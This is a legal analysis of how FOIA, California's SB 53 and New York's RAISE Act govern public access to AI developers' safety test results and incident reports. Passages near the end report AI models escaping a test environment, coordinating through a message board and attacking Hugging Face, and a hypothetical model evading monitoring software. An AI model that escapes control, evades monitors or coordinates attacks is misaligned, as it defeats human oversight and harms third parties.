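The notice must describe the requested information or enclose copies of it. The company then has seven working days from receipt to object, or ten if it asks for more time and a FOIA officer agrees. It must identify the portions it wants withheld and explain why each is a trade secret, or is commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential. If it misses the deadline, the department treats it as having no objection. This can determine whether the information is released, as it did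 for the contractors that did not object in the Ninth Circuit's workforce-report case.

A developer should limit its objections to specific information. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), three insurance companies first told officials only that some of the documents contained confidential information. The officials replied that this was too general, and decided to release much of the material when the companies sent nothing more specific. By contrast, when Lockheed requested the terms of an Air Force contract with McDonnell Douglas, McDonnell Douglas conceded the total price for the first year but contested the release of prices for later years and certain individual items, according to an opinion that FindLaw reproduces. An AI developer might likewise agree to the release of scores it has already published and object to the release of transcripts.

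If the department decides to release the information anyway, it must send the company a second notice with its reasons, a description of what it will release, and the intended release date. That date is seven working days after the company receives the notice, or ten if the department has granted an extension. The company normally has to sue within that period.

The department can skip both notices if it has decided to withhold the information, if the information is already lawfully public, or if another statute requires disclosure. It can also skip the first notice if the company's marking is obviously frivolous, but must still warn the company seven working days before release.

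These procedures have two gaps that matter for AI. They apply to FOIA requests and appeals, so § 4.9 does not require a warning when CAISI decides on its own to publish something. A developer also cannot mark a report that CAISI's staff write as confidential, so it will get notice only if officials recognise that the report may contain its confidential information. Developers therefore have a good reason to ask for advance review in their testing agreements.

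### *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*

In 1979, the Supreme Court explained where a company's right to sue comes from, in a case brought by Chrysler. As a government contractor, Chrysler had to report on the makeup of its workforce. On May 14, 1975, the Defense Logistics Agency told Chrysler that outsiders had requested two documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware: Chrysler's affirmative action plan and a government complaint investigation report that Chrysler had never seen.

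Chrysler objected nine days later. The agency replied the following week that it would release both documents in five days, and Chrysler sued on the day of the planned release. The trial judge temporarily barred the release and later extended the order to similar documents about a plant in Michigan, according to the opinion on Justia.

Chrysler first argued that FOIA's exemptions require agencies to keep exempt records secret, but the Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that one part of FOIA orders agencies to release records and the next part lists records to which that order does not apply, so an agency may still choose to release an exempt record. FOIA also lets judges order an agency to stop withholding records, but not to stop releasing them. In the Privacy Act, by contrast, Congress had expressly required agencies to withhold most records about individuals. FOIA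 alone therefore protects a company's secrets only as far as the agency wants to protect them.

Chrysler's other main argument relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, profits and similar information when the disclosure is "not authorized by law". In 1979, the penalty was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, plus dismissal. The government argued that the Act prevented leaks by individual employees and did not bind an agency acting officially. The Court rejected that argument too. Congress had made the Act by combining three older statutes, two of which expressly covered senior officials.

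However, the Court found no sign that Congress meant to let companies sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself. Chrysler could sue instead under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Anyone harmed by an agency's action can ask a court to set it aside if it is arbitrary or "not in accordance with law". A release that would violate the Trade Secrets Act is not in accordance with law, so a company can sue under the APA to stop it.

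The remaining question was whether any law authorized this release. The agency relied on Labor Department regulations that allowed disclosure of exempt records when it served the public interest. The Court ruled that regulations can provide the necessary authority only if they affect people's rights or obligations, rest on power that Congress delegated, and follow the procedures that Congress requires.

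The Labor Department's regulations met only the first condition. They rested on an executive order against employment discrimination, and Congress had not been concerned with disclosing business secrets when it passed the statutes that might have supported that order. The department had also issued the regulations without giving the public notice and a chance to comment. It could not rely on the general statute that lets department heads manage their own records, either. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether the Trade Secrets Act covered Chrysler's documents.

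The same conditions would limit the government's ability to publish AI test results. A presidential order to publish developers' confidential reports would not by itself provide the authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. Either a statute would have to authorize disclosure, or the Commerce Department would have to issue a regulation, after public comment, under a statute that contemplates such a regulation. It would be simpler to have developers agree to publication when they sign up for testing.

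### What the company must prove

In a reverse-FOIA suit, the submitter must show that the agency acted arbitrarily or contrary to law, as the D.C. Circuit (2010) has explained. This differs from a requester's suit, in which the agency bears the burden of proof and the judge decides the matter afresh. The Supreme Court wrote in *Chrysler* that fresh review is "ordinarily not necessary" in reverse-FOIA suits. The Third Circuit's *Chrysler Corp. v. Schlesinger* (1979), decided after the case was sent back, describes review as limited to the agency record, which is the material officials had before them when they decided.

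The written objection is therefore the most important document in the case. If a developer saves its best evidence for the judge, the judge may not consider it. With its objection, the developer should send a sworn statement that it keeps the results private, a copy of any promise of confidentiality from CAISI, and an explanation of what a rival could learn from each disputed passage. The explanation isn't needed to show that the information is confidential, but it helps with the foreseeable-harm rule. The developer should also write the objection carefully, because it may itself be disclosed under FOIA.

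In *CNA*, for example, federal officials told the insurance companies in April 1977 that a group called Women Employed had requested their affirmative action plans, workforce reports and related government records. The companies' first objection was vague and failed, so they appealed within the government and submitted detailed arguments with a five-volume index. They warned that rivals could infer their strategy from the staffing figures, but officials found the figures out of date and much of the related information already public. The officials decided to release most of the material.

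The companies asked for a hearing and for the chance to question the people officials relied on, but got neither. They later discovered that officials had consulted an outside expert, Professor Boyd Fjelsted. The courts did not let them see his report because it contained analysis and recommendations rather than new facts. If CAISI asked an outside researcher whether a developer's fears were realistic, the developer might also be unable to see the researcher's report.

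The D.C. Circuit held that a judge should decide the facts afresh only if the agency's fact-finding procedures were inadequate, and it found these procedures adequate. The companies and officials had predicted different consequences of release, and the court upheld the officials' view because it was at least as plausible as the companies'. The companies lost in September 1987, more than ten years after the first notice. A court order had kept the records secret for part of that time, so a company can lose its case and still delay disclosure until the information is of little use.

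Submitters sometimes win these lawsuits. In 2002, Canadian Commercial Corporation signed a contract to repair Air Force turbojet engines. A losing bidder requested the contract, and the Air Force decided to release the prices in it. A trial judge barred the release of the prices for individual items but not the hourly labor rates, and the D.C. Circuit also sided with the company, according to Courthouse News' *Court Bars Air Force From Releasing Contract Info*.

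A company usually needs a court order before the judge reaches a final decision, since nobody can recall a record once it is published. To get a preliminary injunction, the company normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). An AI developer should find irreparable harm fairly easy to show for an unpublished training method, but harder for a score that outsiders could reproduce by testing the released model. The public interest could count against the developer if the report describes a danger that the model's users do not know about.

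### How *CNA* turned an option into a prohibition

In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court left open how far the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 overlap. The D.C. Circuit answered in *CNA* that the Act is "at least co-extensive" with the exemption. If Exemption 4 covers a company's information, an agency may not release it unless another statute or a valid regulation authorizes the release.

The Trade Secrets Act, as read in *CNA*, removes the choice that FOIA seems to give officials. Suppose a developer's confidential report reveals a serious weakness in a popular model's filters, and CAISI's director thinks the public should know. FOIA would allow the director to waive Exemption 4, but the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release, and the developer can sue under the APA to stop it.

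The court also held that the Trade Secrets Act does not qualify as a withholding statute under Exemption 3. The Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* (1987) explains that the Act lacks the necessary "rigor or particularity" because it covers a vast range of business information and lets agencies create exceptions by regulation. An agency therefore cannot withhold a record merely by citing the Act. If no FOIA exemption covers the record, FOIA requires its release, and that requirement gives the agency all the legal authority it needs under the Act.

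This point is especially useful for results that CAISI produces itself. The Trade Secrets Act mentions information that officials learn through their own examinations and investigations, not only information "obtained from a person". A developer could therefore argue that the Act covers some of CAISI's findings about how a model works. The argument should fail when someone has requested findings that no exemption covers, because FOIA then authorizes the release. The Supreme Court noted this possibility in *Chrysler* but thought it would rarely matter. It could matter more if CAISI published the same findings without a request, since CAISI might then need to identify another legal authority for the release.

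### Did the 2019 ruling reduce what agencies may release by choice?

*Argus Leader* allowed agencies to withhold more records under Exemption 4. If the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that the exemption covers, agencies are also required to withhold those additional records.

The strongest support comes from later D.C. Circuit decisions that rely on *CNA*. In *Canadian Commercial Corp. v. Dept. of Air Force* (vLex), the court stated that the Trade Secrets Act requires agencies to withhold such information unless another statute or a regulation authorizes disclosure. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Widnall* (vLex), the court explained that Exemption 4 determines what a requester cannot force the government to release, while the Trade Secrets Act protects companies from unauthorized publication. It still treated the two as closely related in scope.

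The government also acknowledged the connection in 1988, when it asked the Supreme Court not to hear the insurance companies' appeal. In a footnote to its brief, *CNA Financial Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Ann McLaughlin, Secretary of Labor*, the Justice Department accepted that the competitive-harm test affected how much each law covered, though not how their scopes compared. If adding the test narrowed both laws, removing it should have widened them.

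There are good arguments against this view. As the Justice Department pointed out in 1988, the court in *CNA* did not need to settle the overlap, because officials had found that the workforce records fell outside Exemption 4 and the judges agreed. The decision also does not bind courts outside the D.C. Circuit, and the Seventh Circuit has suggested a different interpretation.

The two laws are also worded differently. Exemption 4 covers "commercial or financial information", while the Trade Secrets Act lists specific subjects such as processes, operations, confidential statistics and sources of income. In *CNA*, the agency's lawyers argued that the Act covered no more than the three statutes Congress had combined to create it. The D.C. Circuit rejected this after a long study of the Act's history. But a court that started with the text, as the Supreme Court did in *Argus Leader*, might decide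 that a criminal law with its own list of subjects does not expand whenever courts read a word in FOIA more broadly.

Under the foreseeable-harm rule, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it foresees harm from disclosure or other law prohibits disclosure. The exception for other law causes difficulty if, for example, a developer still keeps a four-year-old test result private but nobody could now use it to hurt the company. One can argue that FOIA requires the result's release because no harm is foreseeable, and that this requirement provides the authority the Trade Secrets Act demands. One can also argue that the Act prohibits the release because Exemption 4 covers the result, so the agency may withhold it without showing harm. Both arguments are circular, because the first assumes that the Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit the release and the second assumes that FOIA does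 not authorize it.

The first argument seems better. If the Trade Secrets Act always satisfied the foreseeable-harm rule, the rule would have almost no effect on confidential business information, and the Second Circuit would have had little reason to discuss commercial harm at length in *Seife*. But the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to decide the question in 2025. In *Seife*, *American Small Business League* and the Ninth Circuit's case, requesters sued and the agency defended withholding the information, so none of the courts decided whether a company could stop an agency that wanted to release it.

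Even if the broader ban exists, it may change little for CAISI's voluntary testing program in the D.C. Circuit. *Critical Mass* had removed the harm requirement there for information that companies volunteered. Before 2019, that decision and *CNA* together already barred agencies from choosing to release such information. The broader ban would matter more for test results that the government compels a developer to provide, and in courts that never adopted the distinction between voluntary and required submissions.

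The insurance companies might also have lost under *Argus Leader*, because the workforce reports they wanted to protect were much like those the Ninth Circuit found were not commercial.

### Joining a requester's lawsuit instead

If the agency refuses the request and the requester sues, a company can also ask the judge to let it join the case. The Commerce rule requires the department to tell a submitter promptly about such a lawsuit. The Food Marketing Institute joined *Argus Leader* this way, though only after the trial.

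Joining the lawsuit has advantages for the company. The judge decides afresh whether the exemption applies, without deferring to an agency that wants to release the record. The evidence can also go beyond the agency's file, as the grocery industry's testimony did in *Argus Leader*. The agency is usually on the company's side, at least at first, and can describe its own promises of confidentiality.

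A company can join a requester's lawsuit only if there is one. If CAISI has told a developer that it will release a report next Friday, there may be no such lawsuit, and the developer then has to bring its own. Winning a requester's suit also establishes only that the agency may withhold the record. If officials later decide to release it, the company still needs the Trade Secrets Act to stop them. In a reverse-FOIA suit, by contrast, the company asks the court to forbid the release.

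It is unclear whether any AI developer has brought a reverse-FOIA suit over a safety assessment. Protect Democracy sued ONCD as a requester seeking records. Developers have had few disclosures to contest while the White House withholds its records and CAISI publishes few reports on American models. If the judge in the ONCD case seemed ready to order the release of partners' names, a lab could ask to join the case and argue against releasing its customer list. It would have more reason to do so if the government decided not to appeal.

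### A request for a developer's test report, day by day

In this hypothetical case, a developer gives CAISI a 40-page report on an unreleased model in June 2026 and marks 25 pages as confidential. The developer releases the model in August with a system card. In September, a reporter requests the report from NIST, which proposes to withhold most of the marked pages but disclose four that contain scores similar to those in the system card. The developer does not ask for extra time.

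| Date in 2026 | Event | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | The developer sends the report with 25 pages marked | The marking lasts until June 2036 unless the developer obtains a longer period |
| September 14 | The right office at NIST receives the request | FOIA gives NIST 20 working days to decide |
| September 28 | NIST finds the report and sends notice by certified mail | It also warns the reporter of a possible delay |
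| September 30 | The developer receives the notice | It has seven working days to object |
| October 9 | The developer objects to release of the 25 pages, with a sworn statement from its security chief | This was the last day; a ten-day period would have ended on October 15 |
| October 13 | The 20-day period for NIST's decision ends | The reporter can sue over the delay |
| October 19 | NIST rejects the objection for four pages and sends its second notice | It explains why and describes what it will release |
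| October 21 | The developer receives the second notice | The seven working days before release begin |
| October 28 | The developer sues under the APA and asks for an emergency order | NIST must tell the reporter about the lawsuit |
| October 29 | The judge temporarily bars release of the four pages | NIST can still release pages that nobody disputes |
| October 30 | The planned release date passes | The four pages stay secret while the order lasts |
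| November 12 | The judge hears arguments on a preliminary injunction | NIST's reasons and the October 9 objection are the main evidence |

The calendar excludes weekends and Columbus Day, October 12. The dates when NIST finds the report, makes its decision and appears in court are guesses, and the agency could easily take months longer. The rule includes a warning about delay but does not suspend FOIA's 20-day deadline.

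At the November hearing, the developer would probably fail to block the release of any figure already in the system card. It would have a better chance with the unpublished scores on the same pages. NIST's decision would be vulnerable if officials had treated "similar to published scores" as equivalent to "published" without explaining why. The judge could then send the decision back for a fuller explanation instead of ruling that the scores must stay secret.

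If NIST had accepted the whole objection on October 19, the developer would have had nothing to sue over, but the reporter could have appealed to the Commerce Department until at least mid-January 2027. If the lawyer handling the appeal had then favored release, the department would have had to send the developer a notice of intended release, and the seven working days would have started again.

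## California's exemption for risk summaries under SB 53

SB 53 exempts three kinds of record from the California Public Records Act (CPRA) whatever they contain, so officials can refuse a request without showing that the information is commercial, secret or harmful to release. For those records, developers avoid most of the uncertainty they face under federal law, where they cannot be sure how a judge would apply Exemption 4 to test results they send to CAISI. The exemption is one sentence long and does not cover several other records that the state may hold about the same risks.

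### What developers publish and what they file

Governor Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

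Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
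- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as theft or murder if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code requires large developers to publish on their websites a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarizing the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

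The same section has a separate rule for models that a company uses internally, which may include unreleased models. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing. It does not have to publish the summary.

Section 22757.13 requires all frontier developers, large or not, to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of model weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

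SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report serious dangers or violations of the law to the state Attorney General without retaliation.

The public may therefore read about a risk in one document and be refused another that describes the same risk. Suppose a company's engineers start using a new model in March and the company releases it in August. The summary the company sends to Cal OES in the spring is exempt, but its August transparency report must summarize its assessments of the model. If the company never releases the model, it never has to publish that report.

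### Which records the exemption covers

The exemption, in § 22757.13(f), covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES, reports of internal-use assessments, and reports from the protected employees. Its wording does not quite match the filing duty. Developers must send a "summary" of their internal-use assessments, but the exemption refers to "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" under § 22757.12.

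The exemption probably covers summaries, although a requester could argue that a summary is not a report. The summary is the only document about internal use that § 22757.12 requires developers to send to the state, so the part of the exemption on internal use would cover almost nothing if it excluded summaries. The Legislature also used both words for the same filings in § 22757.13(b), which requires Cal OES to let developers submit "summaries" confidentially and then to limit access to "any reports related to internal use". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the filing a "summary report" in its September 11, 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

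The difference could matter if a developer sends more than the law requires, such as a full 80-page assessment attached to a four-page summary. Section 22757.12 does not require the attachment, so a requester could argue that the developer did not submit it under that section. Cal OES could respond that a full assessment fits the words "report of assessments" even better than a summary does. Cal OES probably has the better argument, but a cautious developer would send only the summary.

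Incident reports raise a similar problem because the exemption covers only a report "of a critical safety incident". The report can come from a developer or a member of the public, since § 22757.13 provides for both. But if a developer volunteers information about an event that doesn't meet the definition, Cal OES has a weaker claim to the exemption. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, although its definition of a critical safety incident refers only to frontier models. Whether the exemption covers those reports is open to dispute, though a judge might be reluctant to order the disclosure of a report that the Legislature asked for.

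The exemption covers only incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A police department that received such a report would need another ground to withhold it.

Cal OES's own notes and analysis are not on the list either. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports, and its staff will presumably write memos about them, but those memos are not "submitted" to Cal OES. If a memo repeats a developer's report, Cal OES could argue that releasing those passages would disclose the exempt report, much as the FAA argued about Boeing's information in *Flyers Rights*. That argument would not cover a staff member's opinion that a company responded too slowly, which Cal OES could withhold only under one of the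 CPRA's general exemptions.

| Record held by the state | Does SB 53's exemption cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summary of internal-use assessments | Almost certainly | The exemption would have little purpose otherwise |
| Developer's letter setting a different filing schedule | Probably not | It reports no assessment |
| Critical safety incident report from a developer or member of the public | Yes | The exemption names it |
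| Developer's 24-hour warning to police | No | The developer did not submit it to Cal OES |
| Cal OES memo analyzing an incident report | Probably not, except for passages that repeat the report | Cal OES wrote it |
| Protected employee's report to the Attorney General | Yes | The exemption names it |
| Report from an employee with no role in managing incident risks | Probably not | SB 53's special employee protections do not apply |
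| Unredacted framework that the Attorney General obtains in an investigation | No | It is not one of the three kinds of record |

A "no" in the table does not mean that the state must release the record, because other exemptions may apply.

### What the CPRA would have protected anyway

The California Court of Appeal described the ordinary rules of the California Public Records Act (CPRA) in *Marken v. Santa Monica–Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a dispute over a teacher's disciplinary file. California enacted the CPRA in 1968 and modeled it on FOIA. An agency generally has ten days to decide whether to provide copies, and can take 14 more in unusual circumstances. A requester who sues and wins recovers attorney fees, while one who loses pays the agency's fees only if the case was clearly frivolous. An agency cannot sue a requester to find out whether it must release a record. The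 Legislature has since renumbered the Act, but SB 53 relies on the same basic system.

Without SB 53's exemption, a developer would have relied mainly on the trade-secret privilege and the CPRA's catch-all exemption. The CPRA exempts records that other state or federal law protects, and California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. To use the catch-all exemption, an agency must show "on the facts of the particular case" that the public interest in withholding a record clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

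These protections would have covered parts of many summaries. For example, a summary might report that an unreleased coding model twice got past the company's monitoring software during internal use. The software's design might be a trade secret. Cal OES could probably use the balancing clause to withhold a step-by-step account of how the model did it, since criminals or another model's users could copy the method. Cal OES would find it harder to justify withholding the fact that this happened twice, because the public has a strong interest in knowing it and a rival or hacker would learn little from it.

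Under SB 53, Cal OES can withhold the whole summary. It only needs to show that the summary belongs to one of the three categories the law exempts. The CPRA ordinarily requires agencies to release the parts of a record that are not exempt, but this does not help a requester here because SB 53 exempts the entire summary.

A federal agency would have to satisfy every part of the Exemption 4 test to withhold the same summary. If the developer later published the summary on its website, the federal exemption would no longer apply. Cal OES could still withhold its copy, although this would serve little purpose.

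### Why the law needed findings

In 2004, California voters amended the state constitution to include a right of access to public records. Under article I, section 3, courts must read a law broadly if it furthers access and narrowly if it limits access. A new statute that limits access must also include findings that demonstrate the interest it protects and the need to protect it.

The Legislature found in section 6 of SB 53 that some details in incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports could endanger people or "compromise the response to an incident" if they became public.

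This explanation is thin for such a broad exemption. It could plausibly cover a live security flaw, but many quarterly summaries will probably contain nothing so dangerous. The findings do not explain why redaction would be inadequate, although SB 53 relies on redaction to protect the same interests in published transparency reports. They also do not mention trade secrets or the risk of retaliation against employees if their reports became public, which seems the most obvious reason to keep those reports secret.

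A requester would still struggle to have the whole exemption struck down, because the Legislature identified an interest and gave a reason for protecting it. The Legislature's findings are more useful to a requester in disputes about records that may not fall within the exemption. For instance, if Cal OES tried to withhold a letter about filing dates, it could hardly claim that releasing the letter would compromise the response to an incident.

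SB 53 also requires a liberal interpretation to achieve its purposes, and Cal OES might cite this requirement to support a broad reading of the exemption. But a statute cannot override the constitution's rule on access, and the Legislature's stated purposes include more transparency.

### How internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to a July 16, 2025, analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers could have chosen the schedule, and they could have redacted sensitive passages if they described and justified the redactions. Incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General.

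The committee proposed adding yearly audits by outside firms, starting in 2030. According to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary of whether the developer had largely followed its own safety protocol within 30 days of finishing an audit. The bill exempted those summaries from the CPRA, along with incident reports and employee reports.

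Lawmakers then dropped the audits, along with the exemption for auditors' summaries. Without audits there would be no summaries to exempt, so dropping the exemption does not suggest that lawmakers had decided the public should see them.

The version of September 5 introduced the present system. It made three changes that affect public access:

- developers would no longer publish internal-use assessments, and would send summaries to the state instead;
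- Cal OES replaced the Attorney General as the office that receives incident reports; and
- the CPRA exemption now covered internal-use assessments.

The committee's September analysis describes these changes as part of a broader effort to narrow the bill and address opponents' concerns. The same round of amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm. At a hearing on the amendments, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described the safety disclosures as "streamlined and simplified", according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

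The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to quarterly filing, calling it unnecessary in a letter quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also warned that Cal OES would need "ironclad safeguards" to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. In support, they cited a passage in which the governor's working group on AI advised caution in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But the working group also wrote in that passage that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, so the passage supports redacting a summary more than withholding all of it.

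Anthropic supported the bill. Its letter mentioned the confidential summaries as one of several requirements that would formalize what leading developers already did.

The official digest, a summary printed at the front of the enacted bill, wrongly describes the exemption as covering risk assessments from "internet use". The section itself, which is the law, refers to "internal use".

### Where the reports can go next

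Under § 22757.13(e), Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, even if the reports are exempt from public records requests. When sending them, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 does not require officials to ask the developer first or to get a promise of secrecy from the recipient.

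This provision does not mention internal-use summaries. A separate rule requires Cal OES to take all necessary precautions to limit access to these summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know". It is unclear whether "personnel" could include people outside the office, but SB 53 does not expressly permit sharing them with anyone.

Whether a transferred incident report stays confidential depends on who receives it. Another California agency could still withhold it under SB 53, because it remains an incident report submitted to Cal OES. The CPRA does not cover the Legislature, which has its own records law. If a legislative committee received a report, its members might also discuss it at a public hearing.

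A report's protection changes most when it goes to a federal agency, because SB 53 creates an exemption only from the CPRA. A forum explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is therefore too broad when it describes incident reports as beyond the reach of "FOIA-type laws". If Cal OES sent CAISI a copy, CAISI would need a FOIA exemption to withhold it. Exemption 3 would not apply, because SB 53 is not a federal statute. Exemption 4 might apply, but only to the confidential commercial information in the report.

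California might also not receive some incident reports. Cal OES may adopt regulations that let developers comply with a federal reporting standard instead of California's, if it is at least substantially equivalent. The federal standard need not require developers to send the state a copy. If a developer reported only to the federal government, FOIA would govern public access to its incident reports. The quarterly summaries would not be affected, because the substitution applies only to § 22757.13.

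From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must report each year to the Legislature and the Governor on the incidents it has reviewed, using anonymized and aggregated information. The Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. Neither annual report is on the list of exempt records, so the public should learn something from them. However, no one has to produce an annual report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many of them described a serious risk.

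### Can Cal OES release a report by choice?

California courts read most exemptions in the California Public Records Act as allowing an agency to withhold a record without requiring it to. In *Marken*, the court described the Act's main list of exemptions as "permissive, not mandatory". An agency can therefore release an exempt record unless another law prohibits it.

SB 53's exemption is in a different code, but its wording is no stronger. It makes the three kinds of record "exempt from" the CPRA and does not forbid disclosure. If Cal OES thought people needed to know about an incident, the exemption alone would not prevent it from publishing the developer's report.

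The need-to-know rule also protects the internal-use summaries, and the more natural reading of it is that Cal OES may not publish them. A duty to limit access to certain personnel is hard to reconcile with posting a summary online. Cal OES might reply that the rule concerns computer security and leaks, and that a release approved by its director is not "unauthorized access", but this doesn't explain why the rule also limits access to certain personnel.

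This difference largely determines whether a developer could stop a release in court. California courts allow a counterpart to the federal reverse-FOIA suit, and *Marken* was the first published appellate decision to allow one. According to the California Court of Appeal, the school district reprimanded Ari Marken, a mathematics teacher at Santa Monica High School, after investigating a student's complaint of sexual harassment. Two years later a parent, Michael Chwe, requested the records, and Marken sued to stop the district from releasing them.

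Chwe argued that the CPRA lets people sue only to obtain records. The judges disagreed, though they acknowledged that the issue was "not free from doubt." A person whose confidential information an agency is about to release has no other way to get a judge to review the decision. The judges therefore allowed Marken to seek a writ of mandate, a court order that makes an official obey the law. They compared this to suing under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, as Chrysler had done.

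The trial judge still refused to block the release, finding that Marken's privacy interest did not outweigh the public's interest in how schools handle alleged misconduct by teachers. The judge ordered the district to black out the names of the student and witnesses. The appeals judges upheld the refusal.

A court can issue a writ to stop a release that the law prohibits, but not to control how an agency uses discretion that the law gives it. The judges gave police personnel files and pupil records as examples of documents that agencies generally have no discretion to disclose. A developer could argue, with a good chance of winning, that the need-to-know rule puts its internal-use summaries in the same category.

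The developer would have a much weaker case for blocking disclosure of an incident report. It would have to find a law outside the exemption that prohibited disclosure. Cal OES's duty to "strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets does not prohibit anything, and it applies when officials transmit a report to another part of government. If they sent a report to the Legislature without considering those risks, a judge might order them to consider them but could not tell them what to decide.

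Unlike the Commerce Department's rule, SB 53 does not require officials to warn submitters before a release, so a developer might learn of one only afterward. A requester who helps defeat a developer's suit to prevent disclosure may have trouble recovering legal costs, because the California Court of Appeal (2018) held that such a suit does not arise under the CPRA, so the Act's rule on attorney fees does not apply.

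### Filing and disclosure in 2026

Cal OES accepts filings through an online portal. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, it invites developers and the public to "confidentially submit" both incident reports and periodic summaries. SB 53 uses the word "confidentially" only for the summaries. The page's wording may reassure someone who files an incident report, but it does not itself make releasing the report illegal.

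A developer on the standard schedule should have filed about three summaries by late November 2026. Cal OES does not give the number of filings on the portal's page. No request for the summaries appears to have become public, and no court appears to have interpreted the exemption. To test the exemption, a requester could start with records outside the three categories, such as letters about filing schedules or a count of the summaries received.

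The Attorney General's office has also revealed little. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim. The office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

In July, in the most serious incident of the year, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI considered it far from clear whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois required a report.

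A change during drafting helps explain the uncertainty. The July 2025 version covered loss of control that damaged property, while the enacted definition requires death or bodily injury. An attack on a company's servers might have met the earlier definition but not the current one. It could still count under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer, depending on the facts of the test and how much the behavior increased catastrophic risk.

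OpenAI and outside investigators published details of the attack themselves. If OpenAI had only filed a report under SB 53, the report would have been exempt from disclosure, and the public might have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymized account.

In August, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes and that none of these events had triggered California's reporting rules. If lawmakers broadened the definition of an incident but kept the exemption unchanged, Cal OES would receive more reports, but requesters would have no greater right to see them.

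SB 53's exemption would not protect records that companies or auditors submit under a different statute, such as SB 813 or AB 1405, two other AI bills signed in September 2026. It is unclear whether either bill creates its own records exemption. Without one, officials who wanted to withhold a filing made under that law would have to justify withholding that particular record under the trade-secret privilege, the balancing clause or another general exemption.

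## How New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom treat the same kinds of record

The AI safety laws of New York and Illinois share much of their text with SB 53 and, like it, exempt whole types of filing from public records requests. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, so developers have not yet had to file anything under them. The United Kingdom has no list of exempt filings, so its officials must apply general exemptions to each piece of information. Under most of those exemptions, they must also weigh the public interest in releasing the information.

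### What New York exempts

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers developers that meet SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and approved an amendment on March 27, 2026.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out the main filing duties. As under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. New York allows 72 hours for an incident report, compared with 15 days in California. The filings go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

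Section 1422 exempts both kinds of filing from New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), the state counterpart to FOIA. However, the exemption for internal-use assessments appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", which deals with documents that developers publish on their own websites, but developers file their summaries under § 1422. SB 53 puts the filing duty and the publication duties in one section, so New York's drafters may have moved the filing duty without updating the reference.

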